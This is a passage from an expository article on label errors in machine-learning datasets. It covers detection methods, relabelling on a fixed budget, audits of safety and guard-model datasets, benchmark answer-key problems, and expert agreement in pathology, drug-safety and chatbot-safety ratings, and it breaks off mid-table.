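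Detectors do much worse on a hard medical task. In *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers with medical knowledge judged whether the diagnosis given for each of 16,577 photographs of skin conditions was clearly wrong. There were 114 different diagnoses, and the combined votes marked 32% of the photographs' labels as errors. *CleanPatrick* then measured how often a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50%, confident learning scored 48%, and the best method, SelfClean, scored 58%. No method found more than 35 errors among the 100 labels it ranked most suspicious, while 100 labels picked at random would contain about 32.

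The reference standard partly explains this result. Three dermatologists checked 400 of the photographs and agreed only modestly with one another (0.42 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa). Their majority verdict matched the crowd's for 67% of the photographs, which probably understates agreement on the whole collection because the sample deliberately covered the full range from clear to uncertain cases. Detectors were also penalised for flagging diagnoses that were probably wrong but still possible, because these did not count as errors. Even so, a hospital that used confident learning to choose which of these labels to review would have done no better than by picking them at random.

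Researchers can avoid depending on human verdicts by planting errors themselves. In *AQuA*, Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) corrupted 2%, 10% or 40% of the labels in 16 datasets and compared four detectors. The neighbour method found the errors best, and confident learning was consistently worst. Errors that depended on an example's content were harder to find than uniform ones.

The ranking needs careful interpretation, however, because the benchmark's main score depends mostly on how a detector handles correct labels. A detector that flagged nothing would average about 76%. Under uniform noise, the neighbour method scored between 73% and 85%, depending on the dataset, and confident learning scored between 16% and 77%. Confident learning must have flagged a large share of the correct labels to get its lowest scores, and even the neighbour method was often barely better than using no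 detector. Removing the flagged examples before training also made little difference to the final classifiers.

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, use a measure closer to what developers need. It is the share of wrong labels that remain after reviewers check as many suspect labels as there are wrong ones. If 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, checking 500 at random leaves 95% of the errors in place, while checking the 500 flagged by a perfect detector leaves none.

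No method was best in every test, but one was always near the top. It averages a network's predicted probabilities over all the passes of training, then compares the average for the given label with that of the most probable other label. Because networks memorise wrong labels late in training, the average for a wrong label stays low. This method needs only one training run. Scoring examples with networks that had not trained on them, as confident learning usually does, did not consistently improve the other methods.

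### Relabelling on a fixed budget

When a label looks suspicious, one reviewer may not be enough to settle it. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, therefore rank examples by how likely the label is to be wrong and how cheaply reviewers could correct it. The priority of an example is

(logarithmic loss on the given label) − (entropy of the classifier's prediction)

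Entropy measures how undecided the classifier is. For the pizza message, the loss is 1.90 and the entropy is 0.42, so the priority is 1.47. The knife message gets 1.20 − 0.61 = 0.59. The message to the teacher gets 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, because the filter is evenly split on it, which suggests that reviewers may be too. Reviewers take turns labelling the highest-priority example until one class has a majority among all its labels, then move on to the next example. They stop when the budget runs out, and the developers can retrain the classifier on the corrected labels along the way.

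With two classes and one label per example, subtracting the entropy doesn't change the order of the suspects, because the priority still falls steadily as the probability of the given label rises, until that probability reaches about 0.78. This may be why the term had little effect on the study's two-class chest X-ray data. It can matter with more classes, where the given label may have a low probability either because the classifier assigns a high probability to one other class or because it spreads the probability across several.

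Bernhardt and colleagues tested the method by simulation on two datasets. One had 10,000 small pictures with about 51 human labels each, so the researchers could draw a simulated reviewer's answer from labels people had given. The other had 26,684 chest X-rays, with error-prone labels based mostly on what a program had extracted from medical records, and better labels from radiologists. To get 90% of labels right, selection based on an ordinary network needed 2.5 times fewer new labels than random selection for the pictures and 3 times fewer for the X-rays. The best variants needed up to 4 times fewer.

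Those savings apply to the easiest part of the work. The X-ray labels were 87.3% correct at the start, so reaching 90% meant removing about a fifth of the errors. For the pictures, which started at 85%, it meant removing a third.

Correcting even part of a test set can change which classifier a developer chooses. In one experiment, 40% of the test labels were wrong in ways that depended on the image. A network trained by co-teaching was 69.9% accurate on the correct labels and another network was 65.8% accurate, but on the noisy labels the second network scored slightly higher, at 46.5% against 45.9%. The two were nearly level after reviewers relabelled 10% of the test set, and the co-teaching network led by 0.6 points after they relabelled 20%. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the test data to an acceptable level before starting on the training data. They also advise that the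 network used to select test labels for review should not be one of the classifiers being tested.

### Rare examples and shared blind spots

Removing suspected mislabelled examples automatically is riskier than reviewing them, because nobody sees what is removed. The correct examples lost this way are mostly from rare classes, which classifiers tend to score too low. Chibane and colleagues illustrated this problem with a toy dataset. They also tested a remedy on 19 real datasets labelled by simple rules, such as treating any film review with the word "pleasant" as positive.

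Without calibration, the detectors removed examples of the rarer classes faster than other examples. Calibration corrects this by adjusting a classifier's scores so that, for example, about 30% of the messages with a threat score of 0.3 are threats. After calibration, the detectors removed both groups at the same rate, and the classifiers trained on the remaining data had a significantly lower loss on clean test labels.

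In a set of text messages, about 90% of them legitimate, the uncalibrated detector's top five suspects were all labelled "spam", and three of them really were spam. Removing those three would have left the filter with fewer examples of spam. The calibrated detector's top suspects included two phone advertisements that the rules had wrongly labelled legitimate.

Calibration started to help with a few dozen examples, but their labels had to be correct. When the calibration examples had the same kinds of errors as the training data, the detectors did about as well as without calibration. The experiments also used clean validation labels, which a developer may not have, to decide how many suspected errors to remove.

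Calibration can't correct a systematic labelling error. As with co-teaching, a detector that flags any label that differs from the filter's prediction would flag the 45% of veiled threats with correct labels and none of the 55% labelled "safe". If the developers delete the flagged examples and retrain the filter, it will learn to classify all such messages as safe.

Confident learning would do less damage here, because the filter's threat score of 0.45 for these messages would probably pass neither threshold. But it would still miss all the errors. The neighbour method has the same weakness, because the nearest neighbours of a veiled threat are other veiled threats, most of them labelled "safe".

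A more powerful classifier may make this worse. Northcutt and colleagues compared networks on test images whose labels reviewers had corrected. Larger networks agreed with the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and with the corrected labels less often, apparently because they had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes better. Bernhardt and colleagues also warn that consistent errors may go undetected. Their simulation was unlikely to reveal such errors, because it treated the majority of human labels, or the radiologists' verdict, as the truth.

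### What a random audit of unflagged labels adds

Checking only the labels that a detector flags shows how many of them are wrong, but not how many wrong labels the detector missed. To estimate that, reviewers also have to check a random sample of the labels it did not flag.

Zhu and colleagues did this for a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Their reviewers checked 1,000 flagged comments and 1,000 random unflagged ones, and found 415 wrong labels in the first group and 189 in the second. Zhu and colleagues report that the method therefore detected 415 of 604 errors, or 69%. But flagged comments made up half of this sample and only 4.82% of the dataset. In the full dataset, the two groups contribute

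flagged: 4.82% × 0.415 = 2.0% of all comments

unflagged: 95.18% × 0.189 = 18.0% of all comments

The method had therefore found about 10% of the errors. Some of the 189 may not be mistakes, because the original labels counted a comment as toxic if at least 30% of its raters had called it toxic, and the reviewers may have used a stricter or looser standard. Either way, correcting only the flagged comments would leave most of the disagreement between the reviewers and the original labels in place.

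The audit also casts doubt on their estimate that the method saves about 90% of the labour of finding toxic comments labelled "non-toxic". The estimate assumes that such comments make up 3% of the dataset. If they made up 10%, people reading at random would find them more often, and the saving would be about 69%.

If reviewers check 300 random unflagged labels and find no errors, developers can be 95% confident that the error rate among unflagged labels is below about 1%. In a dataset of 100,000 messages, that could still leave nearly 1,000 wrong labels, possibly more than the number of real threats. If one unflagged message in 1,000 is a veiled threat labelled "safe", a sample of 300 has about a three in four chance of containing none of them. Developers should therefore sample more heavily where they suspect a blind spot, such as messages with unfamiliar slang, and correct for the uneven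 sampling when they calculate the overall error rate.

The auditors also need information that the labellers lacked. If they read the same isolated messages under the same guidelines, they will probably pass "He takes a long nap on Friday" too. Someone who can read the whole conversation, or a student who knows the slang, is more likely to catch the error.

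## Audits of the data behind safety classifiers

An audit compares the labels in a dataset with those of a second judge, which may be a panel of readers, an expert or a language model. It measures how often the two disagree, which equals the error rate only if the second judge is always right. Suppose the labellers and the auditors each misjudge 10% of the messages, and their mistakes are independent. With two classes, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens for 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the messages. The auditors would report nearly twice the true error rate, and half of their corrections would replace a right label with a wrong one. Shared mistakes lower the reported rate instead, and auditors who made exactly the same mistakes as the labellers would find no errors.

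### Harmlessness datasets checked by algorithm

Zhu and colleagues applied their neighbour method to 11 datasets that developers can use to make language models less harmful. It flagged 6.16% of the labels on average.

| Dataset | Labels flagged |
|---|---|
| Civil Comments (seven labels, including "threat" and "insult") | 2.2% to 5.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 4.5% |
| BeaverTails | 7.0% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.4% |
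| Anthropic Harmless | 15.1% |

Seven of the 11 datasets contain the same two million or so online comments, with a different label in each dataset. The two highest rates are largely due to how Zhu and colleagues prepared the data. The Red-Team data consist of whole conversations in which people try to provoke a chatbot, each with one score for harmfulness. Zhu and colleagues also cut these into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of its conversation. In one flagged exchange, a person asks for help with a plan and the chatbot asks what kind of help they need. This exchange was labelled "harmful", presumably because of something said later in the conversation. The high rate for the Harmless data has a similar cause, the splitting of pairs described in the last section. Without these two datasets, the average rate is 4.5%.

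The rates could also be too low. The last section's audit of unflagged comments implies that reviewers would reject about 20% of the toxicity labels in Civil Comments, four times the share the algorithm flagged. Differing standards may explain part of that gap. They could matter even more for the "threat" label, which Zhu and colleagues gave to any comment that at least 10% of its raters had called a threat.

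Some evidence suggests that the corrections help. Zhu and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, on the original and on the cleaned toxicity labels. Cleaning raised its F1 score from 47 to 54 on the 2,000 comments that people had rechecked, but the algorithm had flagged half of those comments, which exaggerates the benefit. On comments where the original and cleaned labels agreed, the score rose from 72.5 to 74.3.

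### Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data

Pan and colleagues' 39% figure for HH-RLHF, discussed earlier, probably also came from splitting pairs. Two other audits measured different things in the same data and got very different numbers.

To collect the harmlessness part, Anthropic had crowdworkers provoke a chatbot and mark the more harmful of two replies, without giving them a definition of harm. Some asked about violent crimes, and one asked what the chatbot would write in alphabet soup. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the replies recorded as less harmful. They judged 43.7% of these harmful. They judged another 44.5% unhelpful, often because the chatbot had misunderstood or produced nonsense. In the 11.8% they judged acceptable, the chatbot refused or explained why the request was harmful.

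The harmful replies aren't necessarily labelling errors, because a crowdworker may have correctly picked the better of two bad replies. The labels become wrong when a developer treats "less harmful" as "harmless" and uses the labels to train a guard model, a classifier that marks a language model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. By Chehbouni and colleagues' standard, over 40% of the "harmless" labels would then be wrong.

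In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for preference pairs with reversed labels. They flagged pairs whose labels fitted badly with those of similar pairs, then had language models judge them. In the test set of 8,552 pairs, one judge confirmed 191 errors, at least two of three judges confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. These counts give error rates of 2.2%, 1.4% and 0.4%, which exclude any errors among the unflagged pairs.

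Song and colleagues also report that language models trained to be helpful and harmless disagree with the human label on 73% to 83% of the confirmed errors, and on 87% to 95% of those that all three judges confirmed. This is weak evidence that the labels are wrong, because the judges are also language models and may share the same preferences. Repairing or removing the flagged training pairs raised accuracy on the test pairs by only 0.5% to 0.6%.

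### New labels for guard models

People can give a more independent second opinion, but the result then depends on which examples they relabel. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had six students relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guard models. To find hard cases, the researchers trained three classifiers on a tenth of the data and kept prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. The students didn't see the original labels. For each prompt, they wrote a sentence about what the user wanted and rated the harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to "safe" or "harmful". The resulting dataset, AIMS, has 1,275 prompts.

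The new labels matched the originals on 72.5% of the prompts. The students changed 15.2% from "safe" to "harmful" and 12.3% the other way. Most prompts in WildGuardMix are easier than these, so 27.5% is not an estimate of the error rate for the whole dataset. The students also disagreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.55 on 225 prompts that had more than one new annotation. If about half of the prompts are harmful, that corresponds to roughly 78% agreement, only slightly more than their agreement with the original labels.

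Many of the prompts are adversarial, meaning they may hide a harmful request inside a story or a role-play. The students changed the label from "safe" to "harmful" on 18.7% of the adversarial prompts and 7.0% of the others. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that automated labellers are more likely than people to miss harmful intent disguised in this way.

To see which labels were better, they trained the same classifier on each set. Its average F1 score on held-out benchmarks was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the new ones. This gain of 0.011 could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for another of their models, which scored 0.818, ran from 0.807 to 0.830.

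Other developers use a language model as the second judge. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro reread 48,218 texts for a guard model that their company was developing. It changed 20.9% of the labels, 9,738 from unsafe to safe and only 341 from safe to unsafe. Avinash and colleagues say that many of the original labels had relied on keywords, and they checked samples of the changes themselves. But a judge that was more lenient, not more accurate, would also change mostly unsafe labels to safe. Gemini's labels also cover the test set, so the scores favour a guard model trained on those labels over competitors that apply a different standard.

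A label can also change when the policy changes. A moderation policy for a medical website may allow nudity that a policy for a children's app forbids. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired 265 images with varying sets of policies, and 262 were acceptable under some sets and forbidden under others. Even when people could read the policies, they matched the benchmark's labels only 88% to 90% of the time. Auditors who apply one policy to data labelled under another will count differences between the policies as errors.

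Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* by relabelling all the data. Their benchmark, GuardZoo, combines 32,460 examples from nine datasets under a single list of 15 kinds of harm. Three language models from different companies labelled each example, and the researchers accepted a label if all three agreed on whether the example was safe and, if not, on the kinds of harm. The models agreed on 20,133 examples (62%), and human adjudicators decided the other 12,327.

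The 38% of examples that went to people is not an error rate, because it includes examples that all three models labeled unsafe but assigned to different categories of harm. Such disagreements arise easily when 35% of the unsafe examples belong to more than one category. Undetected errors are a greater concern in the other 62%, which the procedure accepted without human review. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and those mistakes go unnoticed when the vote is unanimous. If each model independently misjudged the safety of 10% of examples, all three would be wrong on only 0.1%, but shared mistakes would raise that figure.

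### When language models do the labelling

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found one such shared mistake by comparing seven language models with human raters on Civil Comments. In the main comparison, on 1.25 million comments, 7.6% of the comments were rated toxic by at least half of their raters, while Claude Haiku 5.5 called 22% toxic. Many of Haiku's false alarms were on comments that address somebody. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar word and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater, judged against the other raters, flagged 6% and 10%.

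Haiku's general strictness doesn't explain this. When Yue and Vance limited each model to as many flags as the crowd had made, the models still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more such words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none.

The crowd may be the worse judge, but Yue and Vance have a test that doesn't depend on it. They change the pronoun in a sentence and ask the model again. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". At least one of those verdicts must be wrong, regardless of who supplies the reference standard.

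The bias can reverse a finding about how people behave. Replies deep in a discussion address other people more often, so toxicity appears to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply when Haiku labels the comments, whereas it falls by 0.12 points with the crowd's labels. Also giving Haiku the comment being answered increased the false rise among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level.

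Kappa doesn't reveal the problem, because it counts disagreements without regard to where they occur. When both models flagged as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku had a kappa of 0.31 with the crowd's labels, and Gemma, a model from Google, had 0.26. Yet toxicity rose with depth in Haiku's labels and fell in Gemma's and the crowd's. Yue and Vance proved that even labels with a kappa of 0.9 could show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

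A school filter trained on Haiku's labels would probably raise too many false alarms when students talk to each other directly. Yue and Vance also found the bias in Haiku's labels for Reddit, the social network Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages, but not in its labels for conversations with chatbots, so it may matter less for guard models.

### Errors in test sets

Wrong labels in a test set can lead developers to choose the wrong classifier. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong across ten datasets, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. These figures are minimums because crowdworkers reviewed only the examples that confident learning had flagged as likely mislabeled.

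For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the crowdworkers confirmed errors in 5.8% of the 50,000 images commonly used for testing. Experts then reviewed 1,000 images that the program had not flagged and rejected the labels of 16%, which suggests a total error rate closer to 20%. However, more than half of the rejected images showed both the labelled object and something from another class, and whether that makes the label wrong depends on what the test is for.

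Two complete relabellings give figures in between. Guo (2026) reports in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that 11.1% of the labels are wrong according to one and 15.7% according to the other, counting a label as right if its class appears anywhere in the picture. The two relabellings agree on whether the label is right for 86% of the images, which implies that only about 6% of the labels are wrong according to both, and that the kappa between them is about 0.4. So even for photographs of everyday objects, a second judge's verdict on a single label is far from certain.

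The relabellings also used different methods. In one, people accepted or rejected classes proposed by computer models. In the other, they started afresh and drew a box around every noticeable object. Starting afresh is essential when a label is missing. If someone labelling driving data overlooks a pedestrian, for example, there is no box for a reviewer to check. A detector trained on that image learns to treat the pedestrian as background, and a detector tested on it is marked down for a false alarm if it finds the pedestrian.

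Deliberately hard tests tend to contain more labelling errors, because a classifier fails an example if the example is difficult or if its label is wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the ImageNet images and found 1,892 that all of them got wrong. According to the relabelling with boxes, 61% of these had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are the examples a hard test is meant to contain. Safety researchers who collect prompts that existing guard models get wrong also risk collecting mislabelled examples.

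Careful human selection can reduce the number of wrong labels. ImageNet-A was built from images that classifiers got wrong, but people then chose clear pictures of single objects. When one annotator checked a sample without seeing the labels, about 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. Over 2,000 images with debatable labels were removed from ImageNet-Hard, yet 32% of the images it took from ImageNet still had no correct label.

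Correcting the labels usually changes the ranking of classifiers very little. In Northcutt and colleagues' audit, the order of 34 ImageNet classifiers stayed almost the same. In Guo's audit, correcting the answers for part of ImageNet-Hard moved the ten best models by at most two places. But the order of the 34 classifiers changed much more on the 1,428 ImageNet images for which most crowdworkers chose the label that confident learning had suggested. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first.

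Those images are too few to affect the overall ranking, but they would matter more in a noisier dataset. To simulate one, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of originally mislabelled ones. On corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when that share rose from 2.9% to about 9%. At the crossing point, the two networks' advantages cancel out:

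0.09 × (ResNet-18's lead on the mislabelled images) = 0.91 × (ResNet-50's lead on the rest)

ResNet-18's lead on the mislabelled images must therefore be about ten times ResNet-50's lead on the correctly labelled ones. A developer who tested on the original labels would still have picked ResNet-50, the larger network.

The program chose the images using a ResNet-50's predictions, so the corrected labels are ones that a ResNet had predicted. This may have exaggerated NASNet's fall, but it can't explain why ResNet-18 beat ResNet-50. The simulation also assumes that the additional errors in a noisier dataset would resemble those already found in ImageNet.

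### Answer keys for language models

Tests of language models often have more complicated answer keys, and more can go wrong with them. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was highest for safety and alignment (42.2%), followed by medicine (41.5%), and lowest for mathematics (13.2%). A major problem could be a wrong answer, an ambiguous instruction, missing software or an unreliable grading method. Grading and answer keys accounted for about half of the problems in the safety benchmarks, many of which use another language model as the grader.

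Wang and colleagues compared the findings of a slightly older model with problems that people had already identified in three coding and science benchmarks. The model found between 63% and 83% of the known problems, and between 41% and 58% of its findings matched a known one. The share of its findings that were real problems is probably higher, because the lists of known problems were incomplete. But none of the three benchmarks was about safety, where the right answer is more often in dispute, so the 42.2% figure is quite uncertain.

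Removing the tasks that the audit flagged as faulty changed the rankings of models and raised average scores by almost 10% on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2. Removing any tasks that models tend to fail would raise scores, so the increase alone doesn't show that these tasks were faulty. The audit has independent support for SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI stopped using internally. OpenAI named two of the benchmark's tasks as examples of unreliable grading, and the audit had flagged both.

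Answer keys written by software can be very poor. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) contains 400 questions about hospital records, with reference answers that mostly came from a language-processing program. Stinard, an emergency physician, audited the reference answers to 120 of the questions and found defects in 56% of them. Eight of the 400 reference answers listed a disease as the patient's when the record had it under family history. Another physician might have found a rather different number of defects, since when Stinard and two colleagues judged answers to 100 of the questions, their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.413.

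Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to audit about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks, four of which test judges and reward models. They flagged 874 questions on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to match the answer key. Using the opinions of several strong models, GPT-5.4 classified 81% of the flagged questions as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. These figures imply that 6% to 7% of all the questions are mislabelled or subjective, and that the method missed roughly four in ten of those.

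Strong models both flagged the suspected errors and confirmed them, so the audit could count a correct label as wrong if the models shared a mistaken opinion. Some errors are beyond dispute, though, such as one item where the response marked as better says that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. The makers of new benchmarks copied other errors from older datasets without checking them.

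Such mistakes can raise a model's score. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched the incorrect answer key on mislabelled questions 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It also ranks high on the leaderboard of one of the benchmarks. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs from public preference datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks. Land and Bikel point out that the developers could also have tuned it towards the benchmarks, and that no one can tell from its answers alone which of these happened.

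## How far experts and safety raters agree

The audits in the last section relied on second judges, who often disagreed with one another. Medical researchers have long measured how often qualified people give the same answer, and how often one person gives the same answer twice. Their results show how much consistency to expect even from highly trained labellers.

### Breast biopsies

Allison, Reisch and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding diagnostic variability in breast pathology*, describe how three experienced pathologists prepared the reference standard for B-Path, a large American study. Each read the biopsies alone, and then they met to settle the cases they disagreed on. For the study, 115 pathologists from eight states each read 60 biopsies from a set of 240, with one slide per biopsy. They sorted each biopsy into one of four classes: benign, atypia (abnormal growth that isn't cancer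 but raises the risk of it), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. At least nine months later, 49 of the pathologists read their slides again.

Over 6,900 readings, the pathologists gave the panel's diagnosis 75% of the time.

| Diagnosis | Pathologist matches the panel | Pathologist matches own earlier reading | Two pathologists match |
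|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 84% | 77% |
| Atypia | 48% | 53% | 43% |
| DCIS | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% | 89% |

Pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of atypia 53% of the time, only 10 points more often than they matched a colleague's. If they disagreed because each had a firm but different idea of atypia, each would have repeated their own diagnosis nearly every time. Many of these biopsies seem to lie so close to the line that the same pathologist can put them on either side, so getting all pathologists to draw the line in the same place would help less than their disagreement with each other suggests.

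The panel isn't a gold standard either. Before they met, all three members agreed on 75% of the biopsies. When the eventual consensus was atypia, their individual diagnoses had matched it 80% of the time, and even that figure is inflated because they wrote the consensus themselves. The researchers had no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' later health any better than the participants' did.

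The set contained far more atypia and DCIS than pathologists normally see, so overall agreement is probably higher in everyday practice, but a single diagnosis of atypia is still unreliable. Most biopsies are benign, so even if pathologists only occasionally mistake benign tissue for atypia, they produce many false cases compared with the few real ones. According to The ASCO Post, the researchers estimated that an expert panel would downgrade about half of the diagnoses of atypia that pathologists make from a single slide, and one in five diagnoses of DCIS.

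Developers train classifiers on labels of this kind. For *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures*, three experts labelled 240 biopsy slides in the same way, first alone and then in meetings. A classifier that matched such a panel on 60% of atypia cases would do better than the average pathologist in the table, even though its score would look poor.

### Ultrasound and other images

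In *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon*, two readers each graded breast masses on ultrasound twice using BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mass looks. Kappa between a reader's two sets of grades was 0.64 for one and 0.83 for the other.

How closely readers agree with their own earlier answers may depend on the time between readings. *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis* measured this agreement for features such as the boundary and orientation of a mass. Kappa was 0.77 for readings one month apart, 0.66 at two months and 0.56 at three. Readers may remember some of their answers for a few weeks, so a developer who wants to test labellers' consistency should wait several months between readings.

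In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile cite a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.76, and no expert matched the majority on more than 89% of the images. They conclude that the majority diagnosis represented very few of the experts well.

Random mistakes could also explain the disagreement. Suppose there were two possible diagnoses and each expert independently misdiagnosed 15% of the images. Each would then match the majority about 85% of the time, but the majority would be wrong on only about one image in 800. Agreement figures alone can't show whether the minority answers were mistakes or defensible readings.

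### Did the drug cause it?

After a drug goes on sale, companies, doctors and patients send regulators reports of harm that it may have caused. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets nearly two million a year from industry, according to *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022). An assessor looks at how soon the harm followed the drug and whether another illness or medicine could explain it. If the report includes the information, the assessor also considers whether the harm stopped when the patient stopped the drug and returned when the patient took it again. There is no formula for combining these clues. Experts weigh them together to reach an overall verdict, a method Ball and Dal Pan call "global introspection".

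The usual categories can be illustrated with a woman who develops a rash after starting an antibiotic:

| Category | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| Certain | The rash starts two days after the first dose and nothing else explains it. It clears when she stops the drug and returns when she restarts it. |
| Probable | The same, except that she never restarts the drug. |
| Possible | The timing fits, but she had also started another medicine that causes rashes. |
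| Unlikely | The rash starts months after the last dose, and she has a skin disease. |
| Unassessable | The report gives no dates and no medical history. |

*Trust but Verify*, by Ball, Talal and colleagues, describes an FDA study in which three adjudicators rated reports as certain, probable, possible, unlikely or unassessable to provide labels for a classifier. At least two of the three tended to choose the same category. The researchers then merged the first three categories into one class and the last two into another. All three adjudicators agreed on 61% of the reports.

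Much of this agreement could be due to chance. All three adjudicators agreed on 61% of reports. With only two classes, exactly one of the three possible pairs agreed on each of the other 39%, so the average agreement between two adjudicators was 0.61 + 0.39/3, or 74%. If each adjudicator had put half of the reports in each class, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.48. If each had put 80% of them in the same class, two adjudicators would agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.19.

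The merged class is also awkward for a classifier to learn. "Unlikely" is a judgement about the drug, whereas "unassessable" means that inputs are missing, so a low score could mean either. It seems easier to separate the two questions. Algorithms that only had to recognise reports with enough information reached F1 scores above 0.80, and Ball and Dal Pan say that algorithms for other parts of the task did worse. But the FDA's safety reviewers were unwilling to rely on this kind of sorting alone, because they might miss an important report.

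A few reports come close to having a gold standard. If a patient's kidney stone consists almost entirely of a drug she was taking, the drug must at least have contributed to it. If the bacteria in an infection match those in a contaminated batch of medicine, the medicine is almost certainly the source. Such cases are useful for testing a classifier, but they are easy, so a classifier could get all of them right and still fail on ordinary reports.

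### Conversations with chatbots

Chatbot safety has no objective test against which ratings can be checked. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, therefore collected an unusually large number of opinions. They had 123 Americans of varied age and ethnicity each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" counted as a rating of "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 chose "safe" 61% of the time and "unsafe" 33% of the time, and were unsure about the rest.

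A trust and safety expert had also labelled each conversation, and five other experts had checked the label. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, compared these labels with the crowd's majority vote:

| | Expert label "safe" | Expert label "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority "safe" | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority "unsafe" | 4% | 20% |

The crowd's majority vote and the experts' label disagreed on 34% of the conversations. The crowd rated conversations safe that the experts considered unsafe over seven times as often as the reverse. The experts had labeled half of the conversations safe and half unsafe, so careless mistakes by the crowd should have been about equally common in both directions. The imbalance suggests that the crowd and the experts were applying different standards. A filter that learned the crowd's majority vote perfectly would pass 60% of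 the conversations that the experts considered unsafe.

The experts and the crowd also gave different reasons. The experts cited bias about inherited attributes such as race about twice as often as the crowd (24.6% against 11.6%), while the crowd more often cited harmful advice. Agreement between the two groups, measured with a version of kappa that compares groups of raters, was 0.40 for political content but 0.13 for company policy. In one conversation, a user celebrating the Fourth of July offers to set off fireworks for the chatbot, which says it likes the sound of a Catherine wheel. The experts marked this unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods. Raters who didn't know the policy were unlikely to guess that, and firework laws differ between American states.

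Agreement with the experts also varied with raters' race or ethnicity. In one example, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answers "Great!" The experts labelled this unsafe, as did 71% of Black raters, 70% of Latino raters, 59% of Asian raters and 44% of White raters. With equal numbers from the four groups, 61% would have chosen "unsafe". If four-fifths of the raters had been White and one-fifth Black, 49% would have, so under a majority vote the choice of raters could have decided the label.

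One conversation is weak evidence, especially with only about 25 raters in each group. Over the whole dataset, agreement with the expert labels differed only slightly between groups. It was 0.16 for White raters and between 0.20 and 0.22 for the other ethnic groups, apparently because White raters chose "safe" more often. It was 0.21 for men and 0.19 for women. Even in the lynching example, White raters were almost evenly split. A balanced pool of raters protects against some skewed labels, but much of the disagreement would probably remain among people of the same age, sex and ethnicity.

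### Five sources of disagreement

A slip is an answer that the person who gave it would take back on noticing the mistake. Allison and colleagues analysed 16 hours of transcripts from the pathology panel's meetings and found that some disagreements were slips, in which someone had put a written diagnosis into the wrong category. Others came from missing information, such as a slide with too little tissue on it.

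Readers can also have different thresholds. Two pathologists may see the same degree of abnormality, but only one calls it atypia. Most of the disagreements that Allison and colleagues traced to the pathologists themselves were about whether a case met the criteria, most often for atypia. If a class is vaguely defined, readers may not know where the threshold is meant to be, as with the fireworks. Readers may also agree on what a message means and what the rules say but have different values, so one considers a joke harmless and another finds it degrading.

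The table shows what the usual remedies can do about each source.

| Source | More readers | Better instructions | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Remove most | Help a little | Removes most |
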